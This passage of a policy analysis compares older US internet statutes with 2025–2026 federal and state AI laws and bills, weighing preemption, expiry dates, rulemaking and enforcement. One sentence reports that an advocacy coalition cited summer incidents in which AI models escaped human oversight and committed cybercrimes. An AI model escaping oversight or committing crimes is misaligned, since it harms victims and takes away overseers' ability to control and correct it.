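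A funding bill in September moved the Act's expiry date again, to December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). In early December the Act was days from a third lapse. On November 1, 35 business groups asked negotiators on the annual defense bill to include a ten-year extension. The House version contains one and the Senate version does not (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Democrats won the Senate in November, so Paul will lose the chairmanship in January, but a single senator can still slow a bill by objecting.

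The damage so far seems modest. Michael Daniel, who runs an alliance of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", though the uncertainty may have discouraged new organizations from joining. His larger complaint is that the fight has distracted people from other cybersecurity policy. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the Act does not explicitly cover home routers, industrial control systems or artificial intelligence. A sunset is supposed to make Congress revisit such gaps, but each short renewal has left the 2015 definitions unchanged.

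### When an expiry date produces a bargain

Companies that benefit from a weak or protective law usually need Congress to do nothing. But because the credit-reporting preemption was due to expire, banks and credit bureaus needed a new law by a set date, and members of Congress who wanted consumer rights could ask for something in return. Internet providers also needed Congress to act by a deadline, but hardly anyone in Congress wanted to be blamed for a new tax on people's monthly bills. Although the National Governors Association asked for a narrower definition of internet access, it represented state budgets, and few voters would have noticed the missing revenue.

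If the cybersecurity law expired, states and consumers would regain little power, so no group has a strong reason to offer a trade on cybersecurity. But a lapse would inconvenience companies and the government, which gives anyone willing to let the law expire leverage on other issues, such as social media or health insurance.

A temporary rule also gains defenders while it is in force. By 2003 lenders had worked under uniform national rules for seven years and could explain what they stood to lose. Consumers who might have benefited from a stricter state law had less to defend, because they had never had that law. Internet providers had even longer to get used to the tax ban, since 16 years passed between the first ban and the first serious attempt to make it permanent for every state.

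The consumer side could bargain in 2003 partly because the 1996 limits were narrow. Congress had barred states from regulating some subjects, but not free credit reports. Six states had tried requiring them, so Sanders could ask for something that already worked. A broad moratorium would leave fewer working examples, a risk that also applies to the three-year bar on state laws in the June 2026 AI draft. When the tax ban came up for renewal, there was no tested federal duty to bargain for. In 2022 Congress created a duty to report cyberattacks, but it did so in a separate law, so companies did not have to accept the duty to keep their protections under the 2015 Act.

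A later Congress can always move the date in a spending bill, as it has done with both the tax ban and the cybersecurity law. But the Congress that writes the law can choose what happens if a later one fails to act, and the 1996 design puts the pressure on the industry. Before the 2004 deadline, a Brookings publication urged Congress to delete the date to preserve the balance struck in 1996. Uncertainty does hurt businesses, as Daniel's experience suggests, but deleting the date also ended the consumer side's leverage. A second seven-year term would have brought the bureaus back to Congress at the end of 2010. Instead, the next major change came only after the Equifax breach.

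## What decided whether a statute was strengthened

An expiry date helped consumers gain new rights in credit reporting but led to no concessions from internet providers, so deadlines alone cannot explain why some statutes were strengthened. The table compares the four internet laws with the four comparison cases on other features that might explain it.

| Law | Type of rule | Agency rulemaking | Private right of action | Limits on states | Expiry date | Stricter since | Successors |
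|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 230 (1996) | Immunity | No clear power | No; it blocks suits | Bars inconsistent claims | None | Congress, on sex trafficking only (2018); some courts recently | Repeal bills stalled; separate takedown law for intimate images (2025) |
| COPPA (1998) | Opt-in duty | FTC | No, but some state-law suits | Bars "inconsistent" liability | None | FTC (2013, 2025) | State laws for teenagers; federal update pending |
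| DMCA safe harbors (1998) | Conditional safe harbor | Only a directory of agents | Only over knowingly false notices | Few, since copyright law already excluded states | None | No | SOPA shelved; site-blocking bills pending |
| CAN-SPAM (2003) | Opt-out duty | FTC | Internet providers only | Bars most email rules except on deception | None | Slightly (2006, 2008) | No comparable second law |
| Telephone law (1991) | Consent and do-not-call duties | FCC | Yes, usually $500 a call | Allows stricter in-state rules | None | Registry (2003), TRACED Act (2019), AI voices (2024) | States still pass their own |
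| Internet tax ban (1998) | Moratorium | None | No | Bars taxes on access | Yes, until 2016 | No | Ban now permanent |
| Credit reporting limits (1996) | Duties, with some ceilings | Limited until 2003 | For some violations | Bars stricter rules on listed subjects | 2004, for the limits on states only | FACT Act (2003) | Limits now permanent; free credit freezes (2018) |
| Cybersecurity information sharing (2015) | Safe harbor | None | No | Overrides state disclosure laws | Yes | No | Short renewals; separate reporting duty (2022) |

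COPPA, the telephone law and the credit reporting law became substantially stronger, but no single feature in the table separates them from the other five statutes. Agencies could write rules under COPPA and the telephone law, but they could also do so under CAN-SPAM, which did not become substantially stronger. People could sue under the telephone law but not under COPPA. The credit reporting law was strengthened even though Congress had barred the states from going further on several subjects.

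### What the FTC had to decide

COPPA and CAN-SPAM are the best evidence that rulemaking authority matters but is not enough to ensure that a statute is strengthened. The FTC could write rules under both. It rewrote the COPPA rule twice, adding new categories of data, but under CAN-SPAM it made opting out a little easier and then made no further changes.

The difference probably lies in the questions Congress left open. COPPA lets the FTC add to the definition of personal information, so the FTC had to decide whether each new way of tracking a child counted. Leaving cookies out would also have been a decision, and advocates could have attacked it. CAN-SPAM required few such decisions. The one large power it gave the FTC, to create an email registry, was optional, and using it would have made the FTC responsible for any leak of addresses. The FTC could leave that power unused for decades without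 having to defend the choice each time technology changed.

Rulemaking authority therefore looks more like a precondition than a cause. No agency tightened any of the four laws that do not clearly grant it, and the one attempt, on Section 230 in 2020, ended without a rule.

### Preemption with and without a date

Preemption can keep states from filling gaps in federal law. Florida could fill the gap that the Supreme Court left in the telephone marketing law in 2021, but no state could have done the same for email marketing.

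*Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (Hacker, 2004) describes an older example from health insurance. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) mainly concerned pensions, but a little-noticed clause exempted health plans from state regulation if employers financed them directly. Until then, only states had regulated private health insurance. Companies rushed to set up exempt plans, and afterwards they only had to keep Congress from revising the clause, which proved fairly easy. Meanwhile, the number of uninsured Americans rose, and the exemption repeatedly hindered states that wanted to expand coverage. A preemption clause can gain defenders this way, when companies rearrange their business to fit under it. Hacker chose ERISA to illustrate drift, so this case can't show how often that happens.

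Preemption seems to decide whether states can strengthen a rule but to be less closely tied to whether Congress will. Congress limited state credit reporting laws in 1996 and still added consumer rights in 2003, because the limits were about to lapse. COPPA left the states a good deal of room, yet Congress has not amended it in 28 years.

The timing of preemption may also matter. Fu and Phillips-Robins recount that Congress expanded the Food and Drug Administration's powers step by step through the twentieth century, and first expressly preempted state law in 1966 and 1976, partly in response to well-publicized accidents. By then the agency had decades of experience. CAN-SPAM, by contrast, displaced state law on the day it took effect, before anyone knew whether the federal rule would work.

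### Who needs Congress to act

A simpler explanation is that laws stay weak when an organized group likes them that way. Section 512 of the DMCA fits this explanation. Copyright owners were among the best-organized lobbies in Washington and wanted a stricter law, but online hosts were content with the existing one and only had to prevent change.

The Do Not Call registry does not fit this pattern. Telemarketers were organized too, and they preferred the old company-by-company rule, but Congress backed the registry two days after a judge ruled in their favor. Galvin and Hacker argue that voters seldom lead the effort to update a law, because activists first have to persuade them that inaction caused the harm. The harm of COPPA's actual-knowledge test is much harder to explain than the harm of a sales call at dinner, and parents who helped their children enter a false birth date may not have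 seen it as a harm at all.

Nearly every law benefits someone, so this explanation predicts that nearly every law will stay as it is. It works better if limited to cases where the beneficiaries need nothing from Congress, which excludes lenders in 2003 because they did need something.

### Filters, fingerprints and courts

Private technology can also reduce the pressure on legislators to strengthen a statute. Better spam filters probably did so after 2003, when email users were becoming less annoyed by spam. YouTube's Content ID system fits this pattern less well because it protects copyright owners on only one platform. It has paid large owners billions of dollars since 2007, but the film and music industries backed SOPA in 2011 and were still asking for a staydown rule in 2020.

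Congress can even write private technology into the next law. The TRACED Act required phone companies to use a caller-authentication system that the industry had already developed. A weak statute may also prompt companies to build a substitute. Gmail and Yahoo would have had less reason to write rules for bulk senders if CAN-SPAM had controlled those senders better.

Judges reshaped all four internet laws, sometimes in favor of companies and sometimes against them. They widened Section 230, read section 512 in favor of hosts and limited lawsuits over deceptive email. But in *Jones v. Google* they gave families a remedy that Congress had left out of COPPA, and some have lately narrowed Section 230. These rulings would have been hard to predict from the statutes' design, although vague words such as "inconsistent" and "publisher" gave judges more to decide.

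Court rulings also matter because Congress sometimes responds to them with legislation, as it did over the do-not-call registry and with FOSTA, which it passed about two years after an appeals court ruled for Backpage. It has left most of *Zeran* alone for 29 years. The rulings it responded to had involved an identifiable group of victims or irritated a very large number of voters, while the people harmed by *Zeran* were scattered and most were not famous.

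### Legal blocking and political blocking

CAN-SPAM and Section 230 clearly blocked successors in the legal sense, while COPPA and section 512 stopped few state laws.

There is good evidence of political blocking only for the DMCA, which internet companies cited as a reason to reject SOPA. There is almost none for COPPA or CAN-SPAM.

Bills to change Section 230 keep failing, and *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, suggests that a partisan split is the cause. In 2015, 74 percent of Democrats and 72 percent of Republicans thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country. By 2018, 64 percent of Republicans believed that social media platforms favored liberal views. The resulting disagreement over what platforms should remove would exist even if Section 230 had passed in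 a stronger form. People often cite the failed bills as evidence that the 1996 law used up Congress's willingness to act, but this disagreement is enough to explain them.

Privacy law for adults supports the same conclusion. Congress has never passed a general consumer privacy law, so opponents of a new one can't argue that a modest existing law is enough, yet the bills have still stalled. Tech Policy Press' *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI* notes that preemption has been a major part of that debate, and that large technology companies have complained of a "patchwork" of state laws since Californians adopted a privacy law by ballot initiative in 2020. Leaving states free to legislate produced state laws, but it also gave Congress a new dispute over whether to preempt them.

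### What studies of many laws found

Political scientists have studied this question across far larger sets of laws. In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) found that Congress amends significant laws sooner when they were written by diverse coalitions than when they were written by strong, unified ones, which can agree on what they want and protect it. Later political conditions, court rulings and features of the law itself also affect the odds of amendment. A report on their follow-up project, in the grants database Grantome, adds that laws passed under divided government, when different parties hold the presidency and at least one chamber of Congress, are amended sooner.

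Seven of the eight laws in the table passed under divided government. The exception is CAN-SPAM, which passed when Republicans held the House, the Senate and the White House. It has changed little, which fits the finding. But COPPA and section 512 passed under divided government, and Congress has changed them just as little. The finding describes an average, and several of the eight laws are only parts of larger acts.

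An amendment can weaken a law as well as strengthen it, and Maltzman and Shipan count both kinds. Their measure would include the 2005 amendment that loosened the telephone law's fax ban.

In *Stepping on Congress*, Maltzman, Mark and colleagues (2014) found that courts are also more likely to address a significant law if it passed under divided government or if the two chambers disagreed. This fits Section 230 and the DMCA, although the money at stake would also explain why lawyers kept bringing those cases.

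*After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) followed every federal domestic program created between 1971 and 2003 and found that Congress commonly restructures and ends programs. It is most likely to do so when its partisan makeup differs substantially from that of the Congress that created them. This pattern may not hold for the internet laws. Most programs need money every year, which forces Congress to revisit them, but Section 230 costs the Treasury nothing, so Congress can go for years without voting on it.

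The partisan finding also suggests why consensus statutes might last. A party that opposed a law will want to change it after winning a majority, and neither party opposed a law that passed 97 to 0. The study did not test this inference, but it fits COPPA well.

Research on repeals is less directly relevant, since most of the changes at issue are amendments, but it bears on Section 230, where repeal would remove a protection. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015) describes a statistical model of how long laws last, based on major repeals from 1877 to 2012. In the model, repeal becomes more likely after voters remove the coalition that passed the law, and less likely as the House and Senate move further apart. Ragusa's *Undoing Past Policies*, drawing on a study of every bill introduced in Congress over 60 years, reports that repeals are the type of bill least likely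 to pass either chamber. A repeal can only restore the old rules, so it can't include something for everyone as a new law can. The odds of repeal are highest in a law's first ten years and then fall sharply as people come to depend on it. The current bill to repeal Section 230 was introduced almost 30 years after enactment.

Ragusa also found little evidence that problem-solving explains repeals. The study does not establish that the same is true of amendments, but if it is, documenting a law's defects may do less to change it than its critics hope.

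Hacker's theory of drift explains the eight cases better than any single column of the table. In this theory, what happens to a law depends on how much discretion it gives the people who apply it and how hard it is for the legislature to act. When the legislature is deadlocked, officials with wide discretion adapt the law themselves, as the FTC did with COPPA. If they have little discretion, the law drifts, as section 512 and the autodialer definition did. When legislators can act but the old law has strong defenders, they pass a new law and leave the old one in place, which is roughly what happened with the Take It Down Act and Section 230.

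Hacker developed the theory from American social policy since the 1970s, so the internet laws are a fair test of it. But the theory has a category for every outcome, which makes it hard to disprove. It is more useful as a warning that scholars who count only enacted changes will miss updates that someone prevented, such as the health care reform that failed in the early 1990s and COPPA 2.0.

### Eight laws, most of them famous

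Eight cases are too few to settle much. The table has five columns for a law's design, which could combine in 32 ways even if each had only two possible values, so an explanation that fits all eight laws would be easy to find and might well be wrong. The cases are also not independent. COPPA, the internet tax ban and the DMCA became law within about a week of each other, Wyden helped write both Section 230 and CAN-SPAM, and the FTC enforces several of the eight.

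Most of these laws are also on the list because people still argue about them. A narrow statute that Congress quietly fixed after five years would have attracted few books and law review articles, so the list probably exaggerates how often modest laws get stuck. The list also omits statutes that became irrelevant, which biases it in the opposite direction, though probably less strongly.

### What would have happened otherwise

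Critics of a modest law tend to compare it with the best bill they can imagine, while supporters tend to compare it with having no law. The alternative to CAN-SPAM is unusually easy to identify because California had already passed a stricter law, although a court might have struck it down. For the other three statutes, the alternative is mostly a guess.

Without Section 230, judges would have gone on applying ordinary libel law. The *Stratton Oakmont* decision that alarmed Cox came from a single trial judge, and in 1999 New York's highest court ruled for Prodigy in a different libel case without relying on Section 230. The courts might therefore have fixed the problem themselves and kept something like the newsstand rule. But they might also have taken fifteen years and reached a different answer in each state, and many early forums would have closed in the meantime.

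Adult privacy is a rough comparison for COPPA. Congress passed no similarly modest privacy law for adults in the 1990s, and it still has not passed a strong one. About twenty states have passed general privacy laws, beginning with California in 2018. Children under 13 had two decades of federal protection, even if companies obeyed it poorly, while adults in most states had no comparable protection. The comparison is imperfect because children's privacy is an easier cause to support, but it is evidence that holding out for a better law does not bring one sooner.

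Because of the same uncertainty, we can be less confident that a law blocked its successors politically than that it blocked them legally.

### When a light rule is the right one

Whether a rule is "weak" is partly a matter of opinion. Many people credit the light rules of the 1990s for the growth of the American internet industry. Bullock, who opposed a broad moratorium on state AI laws, still cites the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 and the Internet Tax Freedom Act as evidence that combining deregulation with preemption can be wise. The 1978 act cut federal airline rules and barred state rules on airlines' "rates, routes, or services," but it left in place state laws on matters such as damaged luggage and airport zoning.

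The Vermont law on labeling genetically modified food raises the same difficulty, because a stricter rule can be a worse one. The weaker federal law that replaced it may not have been a loss for consumers. Fu and Phillips-Robins report a broad expert consensus that these foods posed no additional risk, and many people thought prominent labels would confuse shoppers.

Stability also has value because, according to the Grantome report, people who expect Congress to revise or rescind a law have less reason to invest in complying with it. For example, a company is less likely to build a costly system for verifying parents' consent if the requirement may be repealed within two years.

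These are good reasons not to assume that an unamended law has failed. One way around the disagreement is to judge each law by what its sponsors wanted. The Do Not Call registry reduced sales calls from legitimate companies, as intended. CAN-SPAM was meant to reduce spam, but the best study of spam volume found no effect. A 2020 inspector general's report, cited by CSIS, found that many businesses had signed up for the government's automated program for sharing information about cyber threats, but few had shared anything useful. Section 230 protected services that chose to moderate, as Cox wanted, but it also protected those that ignored complaints.

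Preemption makes this kind of judgment harder. Other states could learn from Florida's stricter telephone rule and the state's later retreat from it, but CAN-SPAM has prevented any similar trial of a consent rule for email since 2003. Without one, even supporters of the federal opt-out rule can't show that it was the right choice.

### Laws that Congress leaves alone anyway

Congress may neglect technology laws whatever their design. Under the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, the government could obtain emails more than 180 days old from a provider without a warrant, a rule written when hardly anyone stored email for that long. In 2016 the House voted 419 to 0 to require a warrant. Large technology companies supported the change and no industry stood to lose from it, but the bill died in the Senate. Since even that bill failed, the age of COPPA's text is weak evidence that anything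 about COPPA kept Congress from strengthening it.

Some laws in the table did change, so inertia cannot explain everything. The most informative comparison is between telephone and email marketing, because Congress designed two different laws for the same kind of nuisance. Their results differ partly because the technology made spammers harder to find than telemarketers. That does not explain why a Californian can sue a company over an unwanted recorded sales call but not over an unwanted sales email, when the company is just as easy to find in both cases.

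## AI laws and bills measured against the older statutes

Legislators writing AI laws have reused parts of the older statutes, sometimes openly. The Take It Down Act of 2025 adapts the DMCA's notice-and-takedown system, and the sponsors of the main House bill of 2026 cited COPPA as a model for the bill's enforcement. Most of these laws and bills combine parts of several older ones, so comparing them feature by feature is more useful than looking for a single source.

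### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act comes closer than any other federal AI law to being a narrow consensus statute. It deals with one harm, the publication of real or AI-generated intimate images without the consent of the person shown. Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar sponsored it, and Meta and Snap supported it. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent in February 2025, the House passed it 409 to 2 in April, and President Trump signed it on May 19.

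Knowingly publishing such an image became a federal crime at once, punishable by up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Platforms had until May 19, 2026, to set up a complaint process. This requirement covers websites and apps that mainly host what users post, but not email services or internet access providers. After a valid request, a platform has 48 hours to take the image down and must make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The FTC can seek the same penalties for violations as it can for breaches of its own rules.

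The Take It Down Act's terms address two complaints about the DMCA, that it sets no specific deadline for removal and that it requires a new notice for every copy. The Act also requires hosts to act on a valid notice, whereas a host that ignores a DMCA notice only loses a defense.

The Take It Down Act omits the DMCA's protections for the person who posted the material. It has no counter-notice process and no penalty for a false complaint, and it protects a platform that removes a lawful image in good faith. A company facing a 48-hour deadline and a possible FTC penalty will usually delete in doubtful cases, as websites did after FOSTA. The risk of wrongful removal is smaller than with copyright, because a moderator can recognize an intimate image more easily than a fair use. Still, someone who wants a news photograph or a lawful adult performer's work taken down risks little by filing a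 complaint.

The Act contains no clause overriding state law, and almost every state has its own law on intimate images. The Senate also returned to the subject in January 2026, eight months after the signing, when it passed a bill, listed in Steptoe's tracker, that would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue. The removal duty has been in force for only about six months, too short a time to show how often platforms miss the deadline or remove the wrong images.

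### Three state laws on frontier AI

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and let the state sue developers over catastrophes their models caused. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, a narrower and weaker bill that the AI company Anthropic had endorsed. It took effect on January 1, 2026.

California's SB 53 covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from models they use internally. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a new model. They must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger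 to life. Only the state attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation, but employees can sue if a company punishes them for reporting a danger.

New York also narrowed its AI bill. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law. The agreement cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million and removed the ban on risky releases. But New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, shorter than California's, and created an office in its financial regulator that can write rules. The duties begin on January 1, 2027.

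Illinois legislators passed SB 315 shortly before the main federal draft appeared in June 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, 2026). The bill added the outside audits that California had dropped.

Each of these laws was modest, but within about eight months two other states had borrowed from California's and added something of their own. No state could have built on California's email consent rule this way, because CAN-SPAM displaced it.

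The AI laws and bills resemble COPPA more than any other older statute, because they impose duties on only some companies and rely on public officials to enforce them. They differ in how violations can be detected. Researchers could test children's apps, but nobody outside an AI company can test a model that the company uses only internally. Officials therefore depend heavily on what developers report and what employees are willing to disclose.

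A closer parallel to Illinois's audit clause is the DMCA's provision on "standard technical measures", which depended on an agreement that the industries never reached. Illinois also relies on standards that barely exist and that no agency has clear authority to write, but companies must hire an auditor even without an agreement. The auditors will have to settle on methods as they go, and the companies that choose and pay them will influence the result.

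### The moratorium and the executive order

While the states were passing these laws, Republicans in Congress tried to stop them. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, with no federal safety rule to replace them. The Senate version tied the ban to federal broadband money. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a shorter ban with Cruz, then abandoned it and helped lead the effort to remove the clause. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with only Senator Thom Tillis opposed.

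The moratorium was inspired by the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which was also part of a large spending bill. But the tax ban cost states revenue that few voters missed, while the AI ban threatened state laws that already had defenders, including child safety laws and Tennessee's protection for musicians against AI copies of their voices.

Republican leaders considered adding a similar ban to the annual defense bill that autumn but again dropped it. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order instead. It directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome, and agencies to look for ways to withhold some federal money from states with such laws. It also called for a legislative proposal to override state AI laws, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety.

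A president cannot preempt state law by order. The task force has to persuade a judge that the Constitution or an existing federal statute already forbids the state law, so the order resembles none of the older statutes. The order did signal what the administration wanted from Congress. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the administration opposes state frontier laws because it worries about overregulation, and notes that as recently as 2023 OpenAI was publicly calling for the government to license powerful models.

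### The draft of June 2026

The Great American AI Act, the draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on June 4, 2026, offered the states' critics a three-year halt to state regulation of AI model development in exchange for a federal law that adopted much of what California, New York and Illinois required. The 269-page draft would have applied its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, with fines of up to $1 million a day, Roll Call reported.

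*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes a system in which large developers would publish and follow safety plans, report incidents, submit to outside audits and refrain from punishing whistleblowers. They would also hire private, government-licensed "independent verification organizations" to judge whether their precautions were good enough. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, would run the system on an authorized budget of $100 million a year, up from $15 million. The Secretary of Commerce could set minimum standards and update key definitions by rule, the kind of power the FTC used to extend COPPA to cookies.

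Trahan's office described the enforcement as "cooperative federalism" like that of COPPA and the Clean Air Act, because state attorneys general could enforce the federal rules. The comparison is accurate about enforcement but misleading about who writes the rules. The Clean Air Act generally lets states adopt stricter limits, and the Ninth Circuit has held that COPPA leaves room for state laws that forbid the same conduct. Under the June draft, a state could have enforced the federal rule on developing models but could not have adopted a stricter one until the three years ended.

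Of the older laws, the draft most resembles the credit reporting compromise of 1996, because both set an expiry date only for their limits on the states. Trahan's office said the draft's expiry date would force Congress "to remain engaged on this issue".

The likeness weakens where the draft would have displaced a state rule without replacing it with a comparable federal one. The FAQ gives two California examples. AB 2013 requires developers of any size to publish summaries of their training data, while the draft would have required transparency only at the frontier. SB 942 requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark generated images, audio and video, and the draft would have replaced part of it with voluntary standards. The draft would have imposed a three-year moratorium on the displaced state rules for companies and content that federal duties did not cover.

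The FAQ also said the draft would "federalize" the three state frontier laws. Roll Call pointed out that the draft did not distinguish federalizing a law from preempting it. Brad Carson, the president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and a former Democratic representative, called preemption a "generational mistake". ARI had already begun an advertising campaign in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state. The House Democratic Commission on AI announced its opposition within hours of the release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

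### The FRONTIER Act of July

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill on July 23 that kept the frontier safety part of the draft. It replaced the revenue test that California uses with tiers based partly on spending. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts a company as a large frontier developer if over three years it took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The top tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. *Congress moves at tech pace* noted that the lower tier would cover a laboratory that spends heavily before it has much to sell. It also reported that the sponsors had cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours.

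Suppose hackers copy a large developer's model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and nobody is hurt. California's law does not require a report, because it counts a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. Under the FRONTIER Act, which has no such condition, the company would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of learning enough to suspect the theft, and it could owe up to $30 million if it reported 30 days late. Where California's law does require a report, the penalty for a single late one cannot exceed $1 million.

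The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, renewable on new findings. A company that disobeyed could owe $10 million a day, and a person who willfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years. None of the three state laws includes a similar power.

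The June draft's limits on the states would have covered all regulation of model development, while the July bill's limits cover only transparency, outside audits and incident reporting about catastrophic risk. California's training-data law would probably survive, because the summaries it requires have little to do with catastrophic risk. Trahan's office said the change had answered the main concern of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, which now supported the bill (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan). But the July bill also drops the three-year sunset on the limits, which was the feature most likely to bring the industry back to Congress.

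The bill's wording could matter as much as its scope. It forbids states to "adopt or enforce" laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. A summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, but a court might ask whether an obligation California imposed before the federal law passed is "new". Lawyers were still arguing over the word "inconsistent" in COPPA more than twenty years after Congress passed it.

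The other detail is the definition of a developer. The bill's duties apply only to companies that train models above 10²⁶ operations, but its preemption clause protects anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model of any size. If a company trained a dangerous model with less computing, the federal law would require nothing of it, and no state could make it publish a safety plan or hire an auditor for catastrophic risks. The Under Secretary could not close this gap, because the bill lets that official only raise the computing threshold. The ERISA exemption left a similar gap for employers' health plans.

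Licensed independent verifiers would have their own safe harbor, making them immune from suits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed unless a victim could prove by clear and convincing evidence that willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Even that claim would fail if the verifier had followed the Under Secretary's rules. Some protection is reasonable because a small auditing firm could not afford to insure itself against a billion-dollar disaster. But experience with Section 230 is a reason for caution about an immunity that has no expiry date and covers a party that knows about a danger. The verifier would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. A company that received less urgent recommendations would have to describe its response in writing, but the bill does not expressly require it to adopt them.

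ARI considered the bill better than the June draft but objected that it kept preemption and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations (Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*). The second objection is slightly overstated, since the bill would let any member of the public confidentially report a safety incident. But unlike the June draft, it would not protect an employee who did so from being fired.

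On preemption, CAN-SPAM is the closest of the eight older statutes to the FRONTIER Act. CAN-SPAM displaced state laws permanently, as the FRONTIER Act would, and each threatened a state law that was about to take effect, California's consent rule in 2004 and New York's RAISE Act in 2027. But CAN-SPAM replaced a strict rule with a weak one, while the FRONTIER Act's duties are in several respects stricter than the states'. The nutrition labeling statute, in which Congress wrote tough rules and let the states enforce but not change them, is a better match for the bill as a whole. The bill also handles rulemaking better than CAN-SPAM did. The Under Secretary would have to review the minimum requirements for safety plans every year, so critics could attack a decision to leave them unchanged.

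### Senate talks and a voluntary accord

A separate negotiation became public in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report that Senators John Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were drafting a bill for the most advanced models. Developers would have a duty of care to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court. The draft would override state AI laws. The senators had not published a text and still disagreed about who should test the models.

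The duty of care also appears in the Kids Online Safety Act, where the House and Senate have disagreed over it for more than a year. None of the eight older statutes contains one. A duty of care leaves the details to judges, as the word "publisher" did in Section 230, so it is adaptable but hard to predict.

Days later, a coalition that included ARI, Consumer Reports and Public Citizen wrote to the Senate's leaders asking for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They wanted a federal floor, and warned Congress not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". They cited that summer's incidents, in which AI models had escaped human oversight and in some cases committed cybercrimes.

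The White House meanwhile relied on voluntary commitments, which AI companies signed with Trump on September 29 as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

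The AI accord is not a statute, so it more closely resembles the Direct Marketing Association's do-not-email list of 2000 than any of the older laws. That list bound only the association's members and soon proved inadequate. The accord has an advantage over it, since the signatories include several of the companies that train the most capable models, whereas most spammers never joined the association. But a company that breaks its promise faces no statutory penalty, and a future president could abandon the accord without a vote in Congress.

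Sen. Marsha Blackburn has proposed a different exchange. According to her office's summary, the proposal would require large frontier developers to manage catastrophic risks, publish reports and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security, and it would preempt state laws on the same subject. The White House's science office would recommend updates to Congress every year. Like the Copyright Office under section 512 of the DMCA, it could describe the law's defects but not correct them.

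### From ceilings to floors

Two House proposals released on November 19, about two weeks after Democrats won both houses of Congress, would leave states free to go further. Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow (Targeted News Service). Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the outline of their SAFE AI Act, which Maloy, a Utah Republican, said "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs).

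By early December the SAFE AI Act had become a discussion draft, and Senator Adam Schiff of California had introduced a third proposal, the MONITOR Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that none of the three would preempt stronger state laws, which they call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

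The bills differ in how much they would require in advance. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent verifiers. The MONITOR Act also uses verifiers, but would require developers to get a license before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and hold models to government standards before both release and internal use. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for their models' unintended actions against other people.

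The telephone law of 1991 is the older statute most like the SAFE AI Act. Under both, an agency writes rules, states can pass stricter laws, and people who are harmed can sue. But proving a claim would be harder under the SAFE AI Act. Someone who answers an illegal recorded call can usually show what happened and claim a fixed $500, while someone harmed by an AI system's unintended action may need the developer's own records to prove that the system was the cause. The telephone law also began with simple prohibitions, whereas the SAFE AI Act would ask a regulator to judge matters on which experts disagree.

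The MONITOR Act's license has no equivalent among the eight statutes, all of which let companies act first and face consequences later. Drug approval is a closer precedent.

The table applies the features from the earlier comparison to the laws and to the main bills.

| Law or bill | Type of rule | Agency rulemaking | Private right of action | Limits on states | Expiry date | Closest older law |
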